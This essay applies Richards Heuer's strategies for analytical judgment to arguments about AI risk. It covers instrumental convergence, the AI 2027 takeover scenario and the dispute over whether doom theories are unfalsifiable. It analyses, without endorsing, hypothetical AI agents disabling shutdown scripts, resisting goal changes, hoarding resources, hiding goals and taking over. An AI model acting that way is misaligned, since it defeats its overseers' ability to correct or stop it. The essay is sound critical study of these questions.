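# Richards Heuer's four strategies for analytical judgment, applied to reasoning about AI risk

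## Heuer's chapter and the four strategies

Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018) was a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who studied how intelligence analysts reason from incomplete information. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes four ways they reach conclusions: working out the logic of a particular situation, applying a general theory, comparing the present with the past, and immersing themselves in data until a pattern appears. People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also have incomplete information, since many of their questions concern systems that nobody has built yet, and they tend to reason in much the same four ways.

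### The author and the problem

Heuer earned a philosophy degree in 1950 and joined the CIA a year later. He spent 24 years in its operations branch, mostly abroad, then moved to the analytical branch in 1975, where he eventually headed a unit for methods of political analysis. He retired in 1979 and continued working as a consultant.

The case of Yuri Nosenko did much to turn Heuer toward the study of reasoning. Nosenko, a Soviet KGB officer, had defected to the United States, and CIA officers argued for a decade over whether he was genuine or had been sent to deceive them. In the CIA's memorial *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, the former CIA analyst James Bruce recalls that Heuer read a thousand-page case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, but later found the case in his defense even more persuasive. Both seemed to rest on evidence, and at least one had to be wrong. Heuer decided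 that each side had written a lawyer's brief, picking the evidence that suited its conclusion.

The 1999 book collects articles that Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986 for the CIA's analysts. Chapter 4 first appeared in the summer of 1981 as "Strategies for Analytical Judgment" in *Studies in Intelligence*, the agency's journal. Analysts usually have to draw conclusions from incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory data, and the chapter deals with this difficulty.

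Heuer calls the step from such data to a conclusion "judgment." An analyst makes a judgment by drawing a conclusion from indications and probabilities while the facts remain uncertain, so judgment always goes beyond the available information. A hypothesis is a possible explanation or conclusion that the analyst tests by collecting and presenting evidence. Heuer compares choosing a strategy to pointing a searchlight, because the choice determines which data the analyst pays attention to.

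The chapter doesn't discuss AI, so applying it to AI is an inference, though the book gives that inference some support. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who wrote the introduction, calls Heuer's ideas "applicable to any analytical endeavor". In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the agency's analytical branch, notes that researchers have found the same habits of thought in fields from medicine to stock market analysis. The fit is imperfect because Heuer was thinking mainly of foreign governments, which an analyst can only watch from outside. An AI researcher can often run the same system a thousand times under slightly different conditions, which ought to make some of Heuer's problems easier. But researchers studying AI agents have only a few years of precedent to draw on, compared with centuries for those studying governments.

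### Three strategies and a "non-strategy"

A single question shows how the four differ: will advanced AI agents resist human control? (An agent here is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task.)

An analyst using situational logic treats a case as unique and reasons from its concrete facts to its causes or consequences. If the case involves an actor with goals, the analyst asks what those goals are and which means the actor would think serve them. To assess whether people can control an AI agent, the analyst would take one agent, perhaps a coding agent at a particular company, examine its training, instructions and permissions, and infer what it would do if an operator tried to stop it halfway through a job.

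A theory, in Heuer's sense, is a generalization from many examples that when certain conditions hold, certain others will follow, either with certainty or with some probability. One such generalization about AI might be that systems trained hard to complete tasks tend to work around whatever blocks completion. Anyone who accepts this and knows that a new agent was trained this way will expect it to work around obstacles, even before seeing it do so.

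An analyst using historical comparison picks one or a few past cases that seem similar to the present and assumes that the unknown parts of the present match the known parts of those cases. Someone might compare AI agents with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and caused far more disruption than its author intended, and infer that people who release agents will also lose control of them.

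Data immersion means absorbing information without a stated hypothesis until a pattern seems to emerge, then checking how well the data support it. For example, a researcher might read ten thousand logs of agents at work and form an impression of whether the agents evade supervision.

Heuer counts only the first three as strategies. He calls data immersion a "non-strategy" because, he argues, the meaning of information always depends partly on the reader's assumptions. He does not present the list as complete. For example, he leaves out cases where analysts project their own psychological needs onto the data, because the chapter is about careful and conscientious work.

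The chapter contrasts situational logic with theory in a diagram that amounts to a grid, with countries as the columns and issues as the rows. An analyst using situational logic reads down one column, studying many interrelated issues within one country, as area specialists usually do. An analyst using theory reads along one row, studying one issue across many countries, as social scientists usually do. The grid also works with AI systems as the columns. A researcher using situational logic would then learn everything about one agent, while one using theory would look at how twenty agents respond to a shutdown command. Heuer does not place comparison on the grid. By his definition, it differs from theory mainly because it rests on one case or a few, so one could picture it as a row with most of the cells empty.

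Heuer concedes that the line between situational logic and theory is less clear than it looks in the diagram. An analyst needs some idea of what tends to lead to what in order to pick out the important facts of a situation or name their likely consequences. His example is an election for which the analyst has no current polls. The analyst looks back at past campaigns and judges how voters will react to this one, relying on assumptions about what drives people. These assumptions are a limited kind of theory. They explain only part of the situation, may not hold outside that country, and usually stay implicit.

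Likewise, a researcher examining a single AI agent might think it significant that the agent learned by trial and error, with rewards for success. That judgment relies on a generalization about what such training does to a system. Two people can therefore disagree about the same agent because of theories that neither has stated, even though both believe they are sticking to the facts.

### Choosing among hypotheses

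The strategies help analysts generate and evaluate hypotheses. Selecting one is a separate step, and Heuer says this is where practice often departs furthest from the ideal. Ideally, the analyst draws up a full set of hypotheses, evaluates each one systematically and identifies the one that best fits the data, trying throughout to disprove hypotheses rather than confirm them.

The political scientist Alexander George had listed five shortcuts that policymakers take instead, and Heuer thinks most of them apply to analysts as well:

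- satisficing, or taking the first option that seems good enough
- incrementalism, or considering only small departures from the existing position
- consensus, or taking the option that will win the most agreement, which can mean telling the boss what the boss wants to hear
- reasoning by analogy, or taking the option that seems likely to avoid an earlier mistake or repeat an earlier success
- relying on maxims that separate "good" options from "bad" ones

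Analysts have a further way out, which is to describe the alternatives and leave the reader to decide which is likeliest.

Heuer concentrates on satisficing, which he credits to the economist Herbert Simon. The analyst settles early on the hypothesis that looks most likely, sorts the data by whether they support it, and accepts it if the fit is reasonable. A careful analyst then takes a quick look at the alternatives. Heuer suggests, based on his own experience and conversations with analysts, that most intelligence analysis proceeds in roughly this way.

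Heuer identifies three weaknesses in satisficing. The first is selective perception. Analysts need a tentative hypothesis to organize a mass of information, but people tend to see what they are looking for, so an analyst with the wrong hypothesis may miss information that would have suggested a better one. The second is that analysts may never consider the right answer, because people seldom take the time to work out all the possibilities. The third is that people prefer evidence that confirms a hypothesis to evidence that could disconfirm it, which leads Heuer to the idea of diagnosticity.

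Diagnosticity is the extent to which an item of evidence helps to determine the relative likelihood of rival hypotheses. Heuer's example is a patient with a high temperature. The fever may be excellent evidence that the patient is ill and still give the doctor little help in deciding which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. The chapter gives no formula, but the idea corresponds closely to the likelihood ratio in probability theory. For an item of evidence $E$ and two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$,

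$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how diagnostic the evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of influenza patients, 90% of malaria patients, and 1% of healthy people have a fever. A fever then multiplies the odds of influenza versus health by 90 but doesn't change the odds of influenza versus malaria.

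Suppose that an AI agent, halfway through a task, disables a script that would have shut it down. A satisficing reader might immediately conclude that the agent has a general tendency to keep itself running. But the agent may have treated the script as one more obstacle to finishing the task, or it may have misread its instructions. The observation is alarming under any of these explanations, but it does little to distinguish between them. A more diagnostic test would repeat the episode after the agent has finished its task. An agent with a general tendency to keep itself running should interfere again, while one that disabled the script only to finish the task would have no reason to.

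Heuer advises analysts to consider several hypotheses at once, and he later turned this advice into a written procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The chapter's evidence that this helps comes from Frank Stech, who searched the literature on intelligence successes and found only three accounts detailed enough to show how the analysts had reasoned. All three were from the Second World War, and in each the analysts had tested rival estimates of German behavior against one another. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it cannot show that the method caused the successes without a comparable set of failures.

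### The 2-4-6 experiment

Heuer relies on a psychology experiment for his claim that people seek confirmation, reported in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason gave 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these conformed to a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set the experimenter told them whether it conformed. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

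Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. A typical student guessed "increasing by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, was told that both sets fit, and announced the guess as the rule. The students who were right the first time had tried eight sets on average, and many of those sets broke the rule they had in mind. The students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average. Heuer adds that when other researchers repeated the experiment for a somewhat different purpose, none of their 51 subjects was right the first time.

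Heuer writes that the experimenter encouraged subjects to try as many sequences as they wished. The instructions Wason printed set no time limit, but they asked students to find the rule using as few sequences as possible. This affects how much weight the result can carry, because a student who stopped after three or four was partly doing as asked and looks less careless than in Heuer's retelling.

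Klayman and Ha (1987) make the larger qualification in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They argue that Wason's students were following a "positive test strategy", which means trying cases that should fit if the hypothesis is correct. This is often a sensible way to find errors. It fails in the 2-4-6 task because every set that increases by two also fits the true rule, increasing numbers, so a student who tries only such sets never gets a "no". If the true rule had been narrower than the guess, such as "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have exposed the mistake. For example, the set 1, 3, 5 increases by two, but the experimenter would have rejected it, showing that the guess was wrong.

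A test is useful if it could come out differently were the hypothesis false, and which tests meet this condition depends on how the hypothesis differs from the truth. Take the hypothesis that agents interfere with shutdown when they have an unfinished task. If they actually always interfere, a hundred trials with unfinished tasks will all seem to confirm it, and only a trial with a finished task can reveal the error. If they interfere only when nobody has told them that shutdown takes priority, trials with unfinished tasks and varied instructions will reveal the error. A researcher who does not know which way the hypothesis is wrong needs both kinds of trial.

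Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task that supports Heuer's preference for rival hypotheses. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenter sorted every set into one of two classes, "DAX" and "MED". Subjects then treated the classes as two rules to discover, tried examples of each, and did far better, although the underlying problem was the same.

Heuer notes that a single answer can disprove a hypothesis in the number task, but intelligence evidence usually only makes a hypothesis more or less likely, so an analyst can seldom rule one out. His example is lists of early warning indicators for a military attack, many of which would look the same if the other side were bluffing. Evidence about AI agents is probably more like intelligence evidence, because the same agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

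### Using the strategies together

Heuer thinks no strategy is necessarily better than the others. He recommends using situational logic, theory and comparison at the start of a project, when the aim is to collect every plausible hypothesis, but admits that analysts commonly lack the time or inclination. An analyst who applied this advice to the question about control would study particular agents closely, ask what is generally true of systems with similar training, and look for precedents among earlier technologies. The analyst would then pool the resulting hypotheses before favoring any of them.

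Most people have a preferred strategy, which often comes from their training. Heuer observes that analysts with a background in history or area studies lean toward situational logic, while those from the social sciences rely more on theory and comparison. Senior officials also lean on theory and comparison, because they must make many decisions quickly and cannot master the details of each. He thinks this can put analysts at odds with the officials who read their work, even when both have the same facts.

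In Heuer's personal judgment, intelligence analysts do not generalize enough and many academic scholars generalize too much. His view of analysts concerns the CIA's political analysts of around 1980. It does not show whether people who write about AI generalize too much or too little, since many of them trained in computer science, mathematics or philosophy, and Heuer does not discuss the habits of those fields.

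## Situational logic and theory in first-principles arguments

A first-principles argument derives the behavior of AI systems from general claims about goals, intelligence or training, without relying on observed cases. Several of the best-known arguments that AI is dangerous are of this kind, and they date from before there were capable AI agents to observe. These arguments draw on both situational logic and theory, so they may have the weaknesses that Heuer found in each.

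### How the two strategies go wrong

According to Heuer's chapter, the main weakness of situational logic is that analysts struggle to see a foreign government's options as its leaders see them. That requires knowing the leaders' values, assumptions, and even misunderstandings. Without this knowledge, analysts tend to substitute their own values, an error known as mirror-imaging. Heuer says that analysts who call a foreign government's behavior "irrational" have often projected American values onto that government.

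Situational logic also neglects what people have learned from similar cases. Heuer's example is the growth of separatist movements in places such as Scotland, Corsica, Quebec and Belgium. A specialist on one country could study its political and economic groups, weigh their relative power, and write a detailed report without using any general research on ethnic conflict. Someone who compared many countries might think of a cause the specialist would miss, such as minorities reacting against the uniform culture of the mass media. Heuer suggests that situational logic may be best for short-term estimates and that analysts need more theory the further ahead they look.

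Theory can point to events for which there is little evidence yet, but often without a time frame. Heuer considers the proposition that economic development and an influx of foreign ideas destabilize feudal societies. Applied to Saudi Arabia, it implies that the monarchy will fall, although specialists on the country saw almost no threat to the royal family at the time. The family still rules more than 25 years after the book came out, and the proposition could still prove right. Heuer recommends developing such a theory until it yields early warning indicators that analysts can look for.

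Theory can also give people grounds for ignoring evidence. In the late 1970s, most specialists on Iran seem to have accepted that an authoritarian ruler will use force if threatened, and that popular agitation cannot overthrow a ruler whose security forces are effective and loyal. They concluded that the Shah was safe, and many kept believing this for months after evidence that now looks strong had accumulated against it. The evidence was ambiguous at the time, and they interpreted it according to their beliefs about authoritarian rulers in general.

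Heuer thought that both propositions still seemed valid in retrospect. In a footnote he gives three possible reasons why they led to a wrong estimate:

- The theory's conditions were not met. For example, perhaps the Shah was not really an authoritarian ruler.
- The theory holds only in some circumstances, which somebody needs to specify.
- The theory is sound but only probabilistic, and Iran was an exception.

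The last of these is the hardest to check, because a single failure doesn't reveal whether a theory was wrong or merely unlucky.

### The instrumental convergence argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful, because they would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the reasoning more fully. It goes roughly as follows:

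1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent wants for its own sake.
2. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology, and more resources.
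3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize this.
4. So many intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue these same things as means.

An AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to survive, even if it placed no value on survival itself, because it could calculate more digits if it continued to exist. It would also have reasons to acquire more computers and to stop people from changing its goal, since an agent with a different goal would calculate fewer digits. Even an agent with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips and which, having made them, acquires more resources so that it can keep rechecking its count. This requires that acquiring the extra resources doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about. Bostrom concludes that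 a superintelligent agent with a goal like these would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and that people could be both a resource and a threat.

Bostrom reasons from goals to means, as in situational logic, but does not specify the goal. His conclusion covers intelligent agents in general, so it is as broad as a theory, but he had no sample of superintelligent agents to generalize from. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom compelling but call them "primarily philosophical".

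A deduction with true premises and valid steps doesn't need a sample. Without a sample, the argument depends entirely on those premises and steps. Critics have focused on the move to step 4, which goes from what would be useful to what agents will do.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money, for example, would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments establish only the first.

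The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the argument with decision theory. Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. He draws this function at random and asks whether the agent is then more likely than chance to choose a particular act, meaning with a probability above $1/n$ when $n$ acts are available. He finds biases toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward acts that leave more choices open later, but no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

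Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He also draws the agent's goals at random and finds that power, suitably defined, does help with most of them. But one often can't tell which of two options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants, since control of a shipyard and control of a hospital make different things possible. The thesis predicts more for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent would do at least as well with the power to bring about any outcome as with any lesser option. This is the kind of limiting condition that Heuer asks for in his footnote, but it is not very reassuring because these are the agents that people worry about most.

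Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, which affects what such proofs can show. Thorstad uses this point to criticize a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favor keeping options open and so avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most of these options are crimes, but that doesn't mean he is lucky to want to help, because his upbringing made the other preferences unlikely. Training might do the same for an AI. Counting possible goals can't show whether it does, because that depends on how well training works.

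The same means-ends reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system it would create, much as people do. Bostrom's list includes both improving one's cognition and keeping one's present goals. An agent unsure whether its successor would share its goals would have to choose between the two, and we cannot tell from the general argument which it would choose.

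Heuer's complaint about neglecting similar cases had little force in 2012, when there were few AI agents to study, but it has more now. Gallow concludes that understanding the dangers of AI calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

### Assuming ambition and assuming decency

People who expect AI to seek power may be attributing human ambition to it. Bostrom begins by warning against this. An alien that had evolved might well fear injury or compete for food, but an AI need not care about either and might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom even objects to Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do so. Bostrom's AI would likewise seek resources as a means to its goals.

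The argument doesn't simply attribute human ambition to AI, but Gallow finds a subtler projection in one common defense of it. The defense is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at so little cost that it would have no reason not to. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is assuming something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

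Mirror-imaging can also make people too optimistic. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligent agent would share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as humility or concern for others. Thorstad runs this risk when he draws comparisons with his own scruples, although he also offers some evidence. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that it could apply human morality to the case, but a verbal answer is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act.

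Bostrom allowed that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which puts them somewhere between a copied brain and an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand. It is therefore more reasonable to expect some human traits in them than in an arbitrary AI, though it is not obvious which ones.

### AI 2027

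*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, includes dates and particular companies, which the theory of instrumental convergence does not. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", held up well enough that a reader could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history. In the new scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and soon has superintelligent AI. The scenario has two endings, and the AI takes over in one of them.

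This is nearly pure situational logic. The scenario starts from the companies, governments and technology of 2025 and builds a plausible story by working out what each actor would do next.

Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors explain that they were never confident about 2027. They distinguish the most likely single year from the median, the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. The median can be years later if there is a long tail of late possibilities. Their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved later after publication:

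| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Eli Lifland is a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario. His and his co-authors' forecasts then began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's summer update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecasts slightly further. It estimates that events are moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and that at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically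 feasible, so they would be too early if governments acted to slow it.

Because the scenario has dates, its authors can check it against events, which gives them something like the early warning indicators Heuer wanted for Saudi Arabia. They judge that the early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, was accurate, and that the mid-2026 section was more of a miss, since China's government does not seem to have consolidated the country's AI projects as predicted. The authors are grading their own work, and one miss proves little, but Heuer would expect this kind of miss because it concerns a foreign government's decision.

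### The probability of a story

Another problem with detailed scenarios is that working one out makes it easier to imagine, and people judge events they can easily imagine to be more likely. In chapter 12 of his book, Heuer reports that CIA analysts who studied "unlikely" scenarios usually ended up taking them a little more seriously.

People also combine probabilities badly. If a scenario has three steps, each with a 70% chance, Heuer multiplies them:

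$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

A fourth step at 70% lowers the probability that all the steps hold to 24%. Heuer says that people tend to average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which gives 70%. Averaging also makes added detail persuasive. If a writer instead adds a fourth step with a 95% chance to the original three, the average rises from 70% to 76%, while the true probability falls from 34% to 33%.

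This arithmetic can mislead in the other direction if the steps are related. The general rule for three events is

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. Suppose each step has a 70% chance when considered alone, but $B$ has a 90% chance once $A$ has happened, and $C$ a 95% chance once both have. The scenario then has a probability of about 60%. An AI scenario could easily behave like this, because if AI automates coding sooner than expected, it will probably automate research sooner too. Multiplying the standalone figures would count the same doubt three times.

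The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI deals with this by making each of its six premises conditional on those before it. The premises are that by 2070 powerful AI agents will be possible, people will have strong incentives to build them, aligned ones (those with the goals their designers intended) will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use, some misaligned ones will seek power over people, this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, and that will be a catastrophe. Assigning each premise a probability of 90% gives the conclusion a probability of 53%, while assigning each 70% gives 12%. Modest disagreements about each premise can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Thorstad's version states the premises as separate claims, without the conditions, so multiplying their probabilities would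 be a mistake unless the premises were independent.

There may also be other routes to the same outcome. If a scenario has a 34% chance, and there is a 20% chance that something else produces the outcome when the scenario fails, the outcome has about a 47% chance. Heuer's rule that the least likely step sets an upper limit applies to the whole scenario, but not to its outcome. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says that the main points of *AI 2027* were what its authors thought most likely, while they knew that many of the details were unlikely. The chance that every detail comes true is close to zero, as it would be for any scenario of that length, and this is very little evidence about whether AI will take over.

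### The dispute over unfalsifiability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make perhaps the starkest argument of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

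Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nothing anyone could observe before the catastrophe would count against this theory. They ask for testable predictions about earlier systems, not a hostile superintelligence as proof. They think the most natural prediction is that people would catch today's AIs plotting against them, and people rarely if ever do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendly behavior is poor evidence, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, yet have always declared their theory compatible with whatever happened. The two sides also dispute cases in which models misbehaved, and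 an analogy with evolution.

More than a year earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, had defended theories that predict an event but not when it will happen. In this fictional dialogue, a salesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, points out that everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144% of their investment. A skeptic expects the scheme to collapse but can't say whether it will do so within two years, so the salesman calls the skeptic's theory unfalsifiable. The skeptic replies that a single toss of an ordinary coin has a 50% chance of refuting the claim that it always lands heads and no chance of refuting the claim that it is fair, but this is no reason to believe the first claim. Likewise, someone can be right that a person running toward a cliff will fall without knowing whether it will happen within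 five seconds.

Yudkowsky is right that a theory may be true even if it gives no date. Heuer makes a related point about warnings. An attack might have only a 5% chance of happening in the coming month but a 60% chance over a year, so a low short-term probability may not reduce the need to prepare. But Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory seems to fit every observation made in the meantime.

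Heuer's idea of diagnosticity helps here. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model is friendly and will stay so, and another is that it will act friendly until it is powerful enough not to need to. If both make friendly behavior about equally likely today, observing it barely changes the odds between them. Yudkowsky and Soares are then right to give it little weight, but it doesn't support their hypothesis either, so they need support from elsewhere. We trust the coworker with the cookies because of what we know about coworkers, and Yudkowsky's skeptic distrusts the Ponzi scheme because real investments almost never return a steady 20% a year. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI.

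The skeptic could also ask to see the scheme's accounts before it collapses. The dialogue offers something similar for AI by describing a series of stages. Early models are too simple to have dangerous plans, later ones talk openly about wiping out humanity until training suppresses such talk, and still later ones learn to hide their goals. This is more testable than a prediction of doom alone, but Yudkowsky's example of open talk is Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney), which had already made the news. Barnett and colleagues would presumably call that explaining the data after the fact.

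Part of the disagreement is about how much testing will be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, in which AIs are about as hard to control as a large company such as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. If Barnett and colleagues are right, people will have time to observe such AIs and correct what goes wrong. But they would still have to interpret what they saw, and they might do what the specialists on Iran did, who read months of evidence as confirming what they already believed.

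## Historical comparison in arguments from analogy and base rates

The specialists on Iran relied on a generalization about authoritarian rulers. An analyst without a suitable generalization can instead compare the present with one or a few past cases. People who argue about AI often compare its arrival with the Industrial Revolution, and its training with evolution or with bringing up a child. Some use a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of past cases called a reference class.

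### How comparison goes wrong

Heuer's chapter describes comparison as a shortcut for people who lack the data or theory for the other strategies, or who want to save time. A careful analyst sets out the key elements of the present situation before looking for precedents. Often, though, a precedent is so vivid that it comes to mind before any analysis, and the analyst then sees the present mainly in terms of that one case. People also tend to assume that situations alike in some respects are alike in all respects, including their outcomes.

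Heuer draws on the historian Ernest May, whose 1973 book traced the influence of historical analogies on US foreign policy. May found that policymakers tend to be one generation behind because they are determined to avoid the previous generation's mistakes. In the 1930s they thought their situation resembled the years before the First World War, so they chose isolation, which might have kept the country out of that war but did not prevent the next one. After 1945 they thought communist aggression resembled Nazi aggression, so they chose containment, which could have prevented the Second World War.

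These examples show where the policies came from, but not that both were mistakes. The Cold War ended without a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so containment may also have suited its own time. Heuer gives a clearer case of a bad analogy: some Americans cited Vietnam as a reason to stay out of the 1991 Gulf War, although the terrain in Kuwait and Iraq was much more favorable to American forces. This objection is good because it rests on a specific difference that plainly affects how a war goes.

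Heuer thinks analysts can do better than policymakers because they have more time and know more history. But he considers inference from a single similar case more prone to error than most other kinds. He recommends using comparison to suggest hypotheses and highlight differences, but not to settle a question unless thorough study of both cases has confirmed that they are comparable.

### Hanson's growth forecast

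The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used a comparison of this kind to forecast how fast the world economy might grow. He divided the history of world output into three "modes", hunting, farming and industry, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier one. Within each mode, output or brain size doubled at a steady rate, and each mode's growth was far faster than the one before. Hanson asked what would happen if another transition of about the same size occurred.

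Yudkowsky quotes the following doubling times in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, an essay criticizing the forecast. The last column shows 15 years divided by each speed-up.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Next doubling time if the speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 times | 5 weeks |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times | 3 weeks |
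| Industry | 15 years | 57 times | 14 weeks |

Yudkowsky gives Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks, which doesn't match the 3 to 14 weeks in the table because Hanson fitted two models to the same history. The doubling times in the table come from one model, and the forecast comes from the other.

The simpler model adds up several exponential curves. The model Hanson prefers combines the output of an old economy, $x$, with that of a new one, $y$, as follows:

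$$C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

If $a$ is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger $a$ makes the switch to the new economy more sudden, and an $a$ close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit had an $a$ of 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In this model the Industrial Revolution is therefore still going on, and the 15-year doubling time is a stage on the way from about 900 years to 6.3 years. Hanson starts from 6.3 years instead of 15 and divides it by the model's own speed-ups of about 140 to 250 times, which gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

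The simpler model has to split the Industrial Revolution into two steps, with the economy's doubling time falling from 860 years to 58 and then to 15. If the next transition resembled one of those, the economy would double every one to four years. The forecast doubling time therefore ranges from about a week to four years, depending on the model and the transition, even though the two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%.

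Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The simpler model predicted a 35-fold increase, while the preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the transition to industry too late. The economy also has not moved toward doubling every 6.3 years. It has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2000, which doubles it in a little over 20 years.

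The data are weak too. Hanson's series has only two estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, both of population. He also concedes that the growth of brains is not obviously a growth in output. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had modeled the same history doubted that sophisticated mathematics gave more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate", because the data are so bad.

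Hanson's forecasts have varied. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In a much later passage, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the economy may double "every few months or faster" after a transition sometime in the next few centuries.

Hanson also offers a cause, so the forecast doesn't depend on the pattern alone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that only something affecting the whole economy could speed up growth this much, and that the best candidate is a machine substitute for human labor, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. People could manufacture such workers much faster than they can raise and educate children. He expected the machines to be copies of scanned human brains, which is not how today's AI works, but the argument requires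 only machines that can do most mental work. I find this argument from economic theory more persuasive than the three ratios.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's figures in an essay about the "outside view", which forecasts from a reference class and ignores the details of the case at hand. The "inside view" reasons from those details. Experiments on planning support the outside view. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days early finished one day early, as they said they usually did.

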